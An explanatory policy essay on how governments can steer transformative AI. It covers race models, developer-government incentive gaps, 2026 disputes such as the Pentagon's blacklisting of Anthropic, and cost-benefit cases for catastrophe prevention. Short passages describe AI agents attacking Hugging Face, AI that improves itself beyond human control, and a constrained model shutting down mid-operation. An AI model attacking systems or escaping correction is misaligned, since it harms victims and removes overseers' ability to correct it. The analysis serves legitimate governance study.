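# What governments can do to steer transformative AI toward good long-term outcomes, and how policymakers' support is won

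## What a government would be trying to achieve

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments have responded to the prospect with speeches, joint declarations, testing bodies, statutes and, in late 2026, a lawsuit over a cyberattack that AI agents carried out. A later government can correct most of what AI does to a society, for example by amending a bad copyright rule or compensating people hurt by a faulty product. A few possible effects cannot be reversed, most plainly human extinction, but also a permanent concentration of power. Policy to prevent these effects is awkward for a government because companies and taxpayers bear the cost now, while much of the benefit comes decades later or goes to people not yet born.

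### The basic terms

Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed the comparison with the industrial revolution in 2016. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared his definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous. They still prefer "transformative AI" to "human-level AI", because a system could remake society without matching people at every mental task. Forecasters often use a more quantitative definition, such as economic growth ten times as fast as before or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that was drafted mostly by language models and checked by the authors.

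Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when products bring it into ordinary use, and when it measurably changes jobs, productivity or national security. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption in American factories to raise productivity across the sector. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Safety measures have to track capabilities, because a dangerous one can do harm before anyone sells it, but labour policy can wait for evidence from the labour market.

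Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. In the United States, the word now also has a broader official meaning. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order uses an existing statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, and so would include a spam filter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found departments using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Anyone weighing an American official's promise about "Super Intelligence" has to check which sense the official means.

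A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a legal test for this. According to the National Law Review, the act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose "foundation" model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

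Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The main argument for it is that, if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. Sceptics doubt that anyone can predict a policy's effects so far ahead, or that a government should trade its voters' interests against those of future people. A longtermist measure is a policy whose main benefit comes decades or more ahead, or goes to people not yet born. A government can want such a measure without being longtermist, because people alive today face the same dangers and a cost-benefit analysis can justify the measure by its benefits to them alone.

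### Outcomes that would be hard to undo

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. For example, a country that tried to give up electricity now would very likely lose many lives, because hospitals and trade depend on it. They also use "lock-in" for the way a widely used technology makes alternatives very hard to adopt. Good arrangements can also become irreversible or locked in, which is part of the appeal of acting early.

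Preventing extinction is the goal that needs the least explanation, since nobody would remain to reverse it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe several ways AI could cause it. A superintelligent system might not behave as its makers intended, or it might help someone discover a weapon that is cheap to build and able to destroy humanity. Competition makes both dangers worse, because developers racing to be first have less reason to accept delays for testing.

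Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct or switch off the AI systems that run important parts of the world. Repairing this would require the control that people had lost. People could lose control quickly if early versions of superintelligence built better ones faster than anyone could check them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint (quoted in Giella). People could conceivably also lose control slowly, by coming to depend on AI the way they depend on electricity. A society that had handed its hospitals, power grids and armies to AI systems might find it too disruptive to withdraw them, even after it came to distrust them.

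A concentration of power could last if rulers no longer needed the people who normally undo it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues argue that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public. They also describe a scenario in which a company or state reaches superintelligence first and gains such a large advantage that it decides the future alone.

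How the gains are shared is the easiest of these matters to change later, at least while governments can still tax, but Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to settle it early. Wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so if AI replaces most labour, income will shift toward owners of capital, who can leave it to their children more easily than they can leave talent. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so almost everyone would gain from agreeing now to share the proceeds, much as householders gain from fire insurance. Whoever builds it will have little reason to sign such an agreement afterwards.

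How much weight these arguments deserve depends heavily on how fast AI advances and spreads. If it spreads through the economy as slowly as electricity did, governments will see most of the trouble coming and have decades to correct mistakes, though the harm from a single catastrophic weapon still could not be corrected. If capabilities advance suddenly inside a few companies, the time for correction may be short. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and ask what would follow for policy, without trying to settle the question of speed.

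### Criteria for good policy

Bostrom and colleagues answer with a list of twelve criteria, designed to appeal to people with very different politics. They start from the weight someone gives to a policy objective today, and ask what weight the same person should give it in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In the simplest case, everyone adds the same amount to their current weight. A socialist and a libertarian who disagree about economic equality would then still disagree by as much as before, but both would have reason to move in the same direction. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

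| Criterion | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon | The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission awards support the use of AI in science |
| AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and conditions that encourage their use | A public research agency funds work on controlling systems more capable than their overseers |
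| Conditional stabilisation | Drastic measures in time, if catastrophe would otherwise follow | States suppress the instructions for a cheap "doomsday device" |
| Non-turbulence | Institutions that keep working through rapid change | A legislature debates AI rules before a crisis instead of rushing them through after one |
| Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk | A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI receives a share, because she bears the risk too |
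| Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny fraction of vast wealth for ends that few people oppose | 5% of world output gives everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year |
| Continuity | Stable order, and no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power | Pensions keep their value, and no single firm ends up owning nearly everything |
| Mind crime prevention | No mistreatment of AI systems that can feel | Developers look for signs of sentience before they create and delete thousands of agents in training |
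| Population policy | Coordinated choices about creating new beings, including digital ones | Anyone who creates a digital mind first sets aside money for its upkeep |
| First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can rethink old assumptions and follow a technical argument | A minister can question the scientific advisers' reasoning and need not take their word for it |
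| Speed and decisiveness | Fast decisions with global effect, or slower AI development | States agree a binding limit in weeks, where a treaty would normally take years |
| Adaptability | Rules that change as circumstances do | California reviews its definition of a frontier developer every year |

The doomsday device, the village girl, the basic income and the money set aside for digital minds are all the paper's illustrations. The basic income looks extravagant. By the paper's arithmetic, it would require world output to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, with output per person doubling roughly every 35 years, that would take about two centuries, but the paper predicts that advanced AI will speed growth up substantially.

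The list is more useful for finding what a proposal has left out than for choosing between proposals, because Bostrom and colleagues attach no weights to the criteria and some criteria conflict. Developing AI faster can make it less safe. Conditional stabilisation may require intensive global surveillance, or a single authority that nobody can challenge, and either could produce the concentration of power that continuity is meant to prevent. The two criteria about digital minds matter most to those who think such minds could have moral status. A government that rejects that idea can set mind crime aside and still use most of the rest.

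### Who "the government" is

No single person or body could apply all twelve. A head of government can direct departments and set priorities, but usually needs the legislature to pass new laws and approve new spending. Regulators write and enforce rules within the powers that statutes give them. Security agencies hold secret intelligence about foreign programmes and can limit what others learn. In federal countries, states and provinces pass their own laws, which apply until a national law or order overrides them (pre-emption).

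These divisions extended even to the renaming of AI. Trump's order to rename it binds only the executive branch. Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would ignore the order, except when referring to a model at or near real superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order for state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

The executive branch itself contains several centres of power. In October 2026, Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the other members. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities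 and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. An intelligence chief and a consumer regulator may interpret those instructions quite differently.

### Five degrees of buy-in

Policymakers' support is easiest to judge by what they do. They can acknowledge a risk, sign a statement about it, spend money on reducing it, pass binding laws, or enforce those laws.

Acknowledging the risk commits a government to almost nothing. On 4 December 2026 Trump remarked that the technology "might be too super" and called for a little care. In announcing the Super Intelligence Force, he had described AI as bigger than the industrial revolution and the internet, but he did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Signing a declaration commits a government a little further. In November 2023, 28 countries and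 the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain had already begun to spend that year, with an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Spending counts as buy-in only if it goes toward addressing the risk, so the Genesis Mission awards, which pay for scientific progress, do not count.

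An example of legislation is California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance provisions, both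 far older than frontier AI. An enforcer with broad powers may therefore be able to act before a legislature has written rules for the case.

Policymakers' early support is weak evidence of stronger support later, because those who will never legislate also make speeches. As a made-up example, suppose that one government in five will eventually pass a binding law, and that 90% of those governments acknowledge the risk first, but so do 70% of the others. An acknowledgement then raises the estimated chance of a law only from 20% to about 24%. If instead 60% of the governments that will pass a law spend serious money early on, compared with 10% of the rest, that spending raises the estimate from 20% to 60%.

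Each further degree of support also involves more people who can block it, and draws opponents who had little reason to object to a speech. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill on frontier models than the later SB 53, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". Support can also lapse after a government signs a declaration. The United States and Britain both signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, but declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

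Moving from acknowledging the risk to enforcing measures against it takes several steps, in order. The first is to understand a government's incentives, because an advocate who misjudges what it wants will ask for the wrong thing. The second is to make a case for action that officials can accept on their own terms. Someone then has to choose which powers to use and decide whether to hold off on specific rules for now, as some of those most worried about the risk advise. Lawmakers and voters can support or oppose a measure only once it is defined, so winning them over comes next. Finally, the measure has to survive a change of government, since a law that the next administration repeals will do little about dangers that are decades away.

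## How governments' incentives differ from developers'

A developer that releases a dangerous model keeps most of the profit if nothing goes wrong, but if something does, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The standard example is a factory owner who saves money by not filtering smoke that people downwind then breathe. The usual remedy is for a government to tax or limit the smoke. This works if the government cares more about the people downwind than about the factory's output, a condition that is only partly met for AI.

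### What a delay costs, and who pays

A company can't lose more than it is worth. Limited liability caps its shareholders' losses at what they invested, however many people the company's product harms.

In a made-up example, a developer worth $900 billion could delay a new model by three months for extra safety testing. The delay would cost the developer $10 billion in profit, $7 billion of which would go to rivals, and the wait would cost customers another $2 billion. It would also lower the chance of the model causing a global catastrophe by one in a thousand. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

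| | The developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $10 billion in profit | $5 billion ($3 billion in profit that nobody earns, plus the customers' $2 billion) |
| Benefit of the delay | $0.9 billion, a thousandth of the company's value | 5 million lives on average, a thousandth of 5 billion |
| Result | Loses $9.1 billion | Pays $1,000 per life saved |

The delay's costs, like its benefits, differ for the developer and society, because the $7 billion that moves to rivals is a loss only to the developer. On these figures, the developer would profit only if the delay cut the risk by more than about one in 90. If society values a life at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, a cut of one in 10 million would justify the delay. A government that counted only American lives would need a cut of roughly one in 380,000. So for a very wide range of risk reductions,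 a government should want the delay and the developer should not.

The example leaves out that executives and engineers would die in a global catastrophe too, and presumably care about more than the share price. It also leaves out that the developer captures only part of the good its product does. If the model would have saved 6 million lives during those three months, for example by speeding up medical research, the delay would be a mistake, and the company's accounts would not show that either. The externality argument gives a strong reason not to leave the decision to the developer, but a government still has to estimate the risks and benefits for itself.

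Shulman and Thornley give another reason for caution when several developers could each release a dangerous system. The developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release first, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer even if the industry judges the danger correctly on average. A single government decision covering all developers would avoid this problem, unless the government itself underestimates the danger.

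### The race model

Competition makes the problem worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

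A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

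In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any rival's. All the teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *se*ε/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. While it gives less than 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

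Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The percentages below come from setting μ = 2 in their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
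| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster in the race model, with μ = 2*

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. More teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. When the importance of capability (μ) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

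Armstrong and colleagues find that teams racing to build AI are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. Governments that want developers to disclose their capabilities could therefore have a regulator learn them in confidence, without telling rivals, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust between teams. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number of racers but could concentrate power.

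In the model, the teams themselves would also benefit from a rule that bound them all. With five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team picks a safety level of 0.4 and has an 8% chance of building a working AI. If a regulator forced all five to be totally safe, that chance would rise to 20%, because each team would still be equally likely to win and the winner's AI would always work. No team would choose total safety alone.

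The model is too simple to predict actual risks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams might have vague information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, or adjust their precautions over time. In *AI arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, commenters objected that safety can improve performance, since an AI has to be reliable to be useful in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The modelled race also has only one finish line, whereas actual developers release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. The payoffs cover only the teams, so the model leaves out harm to everyone else. The race is dangerous even when the teams would lose everything in a disaster, and this externality adds to the danger.

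### What developers and governments answer to

Developers answer to investors as well as to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Judge* (2026). To sell shares, a company has to convince buyers that it will keep growing, and after listing it must report its results every quarter. Those results would reflect a voluntary delay but not a catastrophe that the delay prevented. Former senator Joe Manchin proposed using this pressure by freezing every AI share offering until Congress passes a law (Shalev (2026), in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*).

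A government has more reason than a company to care about a catastrophe, since its own citizens would be among the dead. It also has at least five other interests:

- **Re-election.** Politicians tend to favour results that arrive before the next vote. A disaster that never happens wins them little credit, though voters who already worry about AI can reward a politician for acting on it.
- **Growth and tax revenue.** The United States collects about a quarter of national income in tax, so its governments share in whatever AI adds to the economy.
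- **Military advantage.** A state that slows its own developers may fear that a rival state will not slow down.
- **Bureaucratic turf.** Agencies defend their authority and budgets. A new AI department would have to take powers from existing ones, which would have reason to resist.
- **Ties to industry.** Officials buy from developers, depend on them for technical advice and sometimes go to work for them.

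Sceptics of regulation point to the opposite bias. An official who approves a product that kills people may lose their job, but one who blocks a useful product rarely hears from the people it would have helped. Regulators can therefore be too cautious, especially about harms that are easy to trace to a decision. The table below compares the pressures on the two sides. In it, "too little caution" refers to catastrophic risks.

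| Pressure | On developers | On governments | Do both push toward too little caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Another company may release first | Another state may gain a military lead | Yes |
| Time | The next quarter or share offering | The next election | Yes |
| Money | Revenue and share price | Growth, jobs and tax revenue | Yes |
| Military demand | Contracts | Stronger armed forces | Usually, though a developer may refuse some uses |
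| Harm to outsiders | Losses stop at the company's value | Citizens are among the victims, but foreigners and future people have no vote | Partly, as governments have more reason to be careful |
| Blame after an accident | Lawsuits and lost customers | Lost votes and careers | No, both have a reason to be careful |
| Control | Freedom to decide what to build and sell | Authority over companies | No, they pull against each other |

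The first three rows are the most worrying because the government has little reason to correct the developer's mistake in those cases. Two disputes in 2026 show these pressures in practice. In both, the developers asked for more caution than the president or the Pentagon wanted.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate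 the surveillance AI makes possible. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" to national security, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

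He used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and Trump's government-wide ban, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

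The appeals court's decision depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

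The Pentagon has a serious argument, because a military that depends on a model needs to know that it will work in the middle of an operation. The appeals court's majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. But a company that will not supply mass surveillance can hold back a would-be autocrat, much as soldiers and officials can by refusing to cooperate. How someone weighs these arguments probably depends on whether they fear an unaccountable company or an unaccountable government more.

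The dispute also reverses the usual externality argument, because the developer tried to protect people outside the contract who would be at risk from a faulty autonomous weapon or mass surveillance. The government then used competition between developers to press for fewer limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier but objected to it punishing Anthropic as well. The punishment matters for incentives because other developers could see the consequences of refusing. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before its share offering.

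Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief supporting it, as did technology trade associations. Lawyers also appeared in support of Anthropic for a group that included Investor Advocates for Social Justice. These supporters may have acted on principle, or they may have feared that the government could treat them the same way. Either way, industry and investors do not always push for speed.

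### The calls for oversight in September 2026

The second dispute began on the weekend of 12 September, when Amodei called on governments to "pace" frontier AI development, arguing that capabilities were advancing too fast for existing safeguards. According to Shuster (2026), in *Trump's Easiest Layup. He May Still Miss*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Elon Musk of xAI also asked the industry to slow down. Trump responded that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

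Incentives largely explain why companies would request oversight and a president would refuse it. In the made-up example, a developer that delayed alone would lose $10 billion, of which $7 billion would go to rivals. If a rule required every developer to delay, it would lose only $3 billion, and its rivals' models would be safer too. It would still need some concern for other people, or a higher estimate of the danger, to want the delay, but much less than if it delayed alone.

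Trump also faced competitive pressure, in his case from China. An American rule would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so the country would be in the same position as a company that delays alone. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump saw AI leadership mainly as a contest with China. Senator Bernie Sanders thought Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". Both explanations could be true. Trump may also have disbelieved the warnings, in which case changing his incentives would do little without better evidence.

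Other American politicians made different choices. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress, but that potential 2028 presidential candidates were already hurrying to publish AI plans. Elections can evidently push politicians toward action as well as away from it. Trump's position also changed, at least in tone. He announced the Super Intelligence Force in October and called for a little care in December.

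### Why developers ask for regulation

Sincere concern is the simplest explanation for the developers' requests, and there is some evidence for it. Amodei had been writing about the risks long before September, and Anthropic gave up a large customer to keep two limits in its contract. Staff at other companies have also supported rules that would hurt their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill, which would ban something their employers might otherwise build. But employees do not set company policy, and Anthropic's refusal concerned military uses. The refusal shows that the company will lose money over a principle, but it is weaker evidence about whether the rules it wants for the whole industry are good.

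Another explanation is that developers want protection from competitors. Testing and paperwork cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a small one, and a slowdown helps the leader stay ahead. Trump's allies called the companies' concerns self-serving. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports a related criticism from experts and former government evaluators, that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to doubt the danger, but it also counts against the self-interest explanation, unless the companies expect the rules to be mild. The effect on competition also depends on the details of the rules. California's SB 53, for example, reserves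 its heaviest duties for large developers, so a safety law does not have to crush small firms.

Developers may also want to shift responsibility. If a government sets a standard and a model that meets it causes harm, the company can point to its compliance, which could help it in a case like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If the government does nothing, the company can say it asked for rules and kept building because nobody else would stop.

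All three motives could easily coexist in the same company, or the same person, and a public request for regulation is weak evidence for any of them because a developer gives up so little by making it. A developer would show concern more convincingly by doing something that requires it to sacrifice more, such as supporting a specific bill that binds it more tightly than its rivals, letting outsiders inspect its models before any law requires it, or stopping its lobbyists from weakening the bill. By that standard, the September calls were closer to acknowledging a risk than to accepting a binding rule.

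Policymakers can usually decide whether to adopt a rule that a company supports without knowing the company's motives, by asking whether the rule would still be worth having if those motives were purely selfish. A slowdown that applied to every frontier developer might well meet this standard, because it would ease the race whatever the companies' motives, but letting the same companies write the safety tests they must pass would not.

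## Making a case that does not depend on longtermism

An official who wants money for AI safety has to justify it to a treasury and eventually to voters, and an appeal to the interests of people who may live in a thousand years will persuade few of them. In their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use to judge road-safety and pollution rules supports far more spending on preventing catastrophe, even if future generations do not matter at all.

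### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

The best-known argument for longtermism is that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, that their lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better. If so, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

Shulman and Thornley object that this argument justifies too much. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion good lives, to use a made-up figure, then lowering its probability by one in a million would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. A government that believed this could justify almost any sacrifice. It might pay researchers in risky fields large salaries to do something else, or build underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks.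 Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. The objection leaves open whether the longtermist argument is true.

They expect a government that followed cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential) as one that followed longtermism. Both would begin with the same cheap measures, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, because governments spend so little on them now. Later measures achieve less, partly because they overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would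 halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

### The calculation

The calculation uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley assume that the three risks are independent and constant over time, and that any of these events would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people.

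| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Chance in the next decade | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one this decade | 5/9 × 1.85%, less the 6% or so who die of something else | About 1% |
| American lives saved by cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
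| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, at a discount rate of 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Part that benefits Americans already alive | 80% | $517 billion |

The $7 million is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley chose the bottom of the U.S. Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The department's central figure for 2025 is $14.2 million, which would double the result to about $1.3 trillion. They also cautiously assume that the government pays for everything at the start and that the risk falls only at the end of the decade.

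They estimate that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would achieve this reduction. Most of the money would go to biodefence, including about $176 billion for things like vaccines and protective equipment and $122 billion for a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. The package passes the test even if the government counts only the benefits to Americans alive today.

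The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which no data directly support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. Their best guess is five in 1,000, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. Also using the department's central figure for 2021 and a 3% discount rate makes the benefits more than 20 times the cost. Ord's 10% for AI is not quite the right input either, because an AI system that took permanent control without killing many people would count as an existential catastrophe but not as a global catastrophe under Shulman and Thornley's definition.

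Shulman and Thornley also rely on cost-benefit analysis being standard practice. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that paid too little attention to them. These orders do not bind Congress, which would have to approve most of the $400 billion, and the practice has weakened. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved when it sets rules for two major air pollutants, saying its past figures were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026)). Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the valuation method, warned in Carrier Management (2026) that abandoning it would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental rules. Officials who consider the health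 benefits of cleaner air too uncertain to value are unlikely to accept an estimate of deaths from superintelligence.

### AI on its own

AI gets such a small part of the package that the total is weak evidence of whether the AI spending is worthwhile. Ord's 10% estimate for AI alone implies a risk of 1.05% per decade and about a one-in-180 chance that any given American dies in an AI catastrophe. Under the same cautious assumptions as before, a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by one in 65,000. If the true risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate, each American's chance of dying is about one in 1,900, a bit less than half the chance of dying in a car crash.

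The table below shows what a made-up $10 billion programme would be worth if, when it works, it removes 5% of the AI risk.

| AI risk over 100 years | Chance that the programme works | Value of the programme | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | $338 billion | $34 |
| 10% | 10% | $34 billion | $3.40 |
| 1% | 100% | $32 billion | $3.20 |
| 1% | 10% | $3.2 billion | $0.32 |
| Any | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

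The programme is still worthwhile if the risk is ten times lower or if the programme has only a one-in-ten chance of working, but not if both are true. If it fails completely, it costs each American about $30. Expensive measures have much less room for error. A slowdown that removed the same 5% of the risk but cost 1% of GDP for a year, about $310 billion, would barely pass in the first row and fail in all the others.

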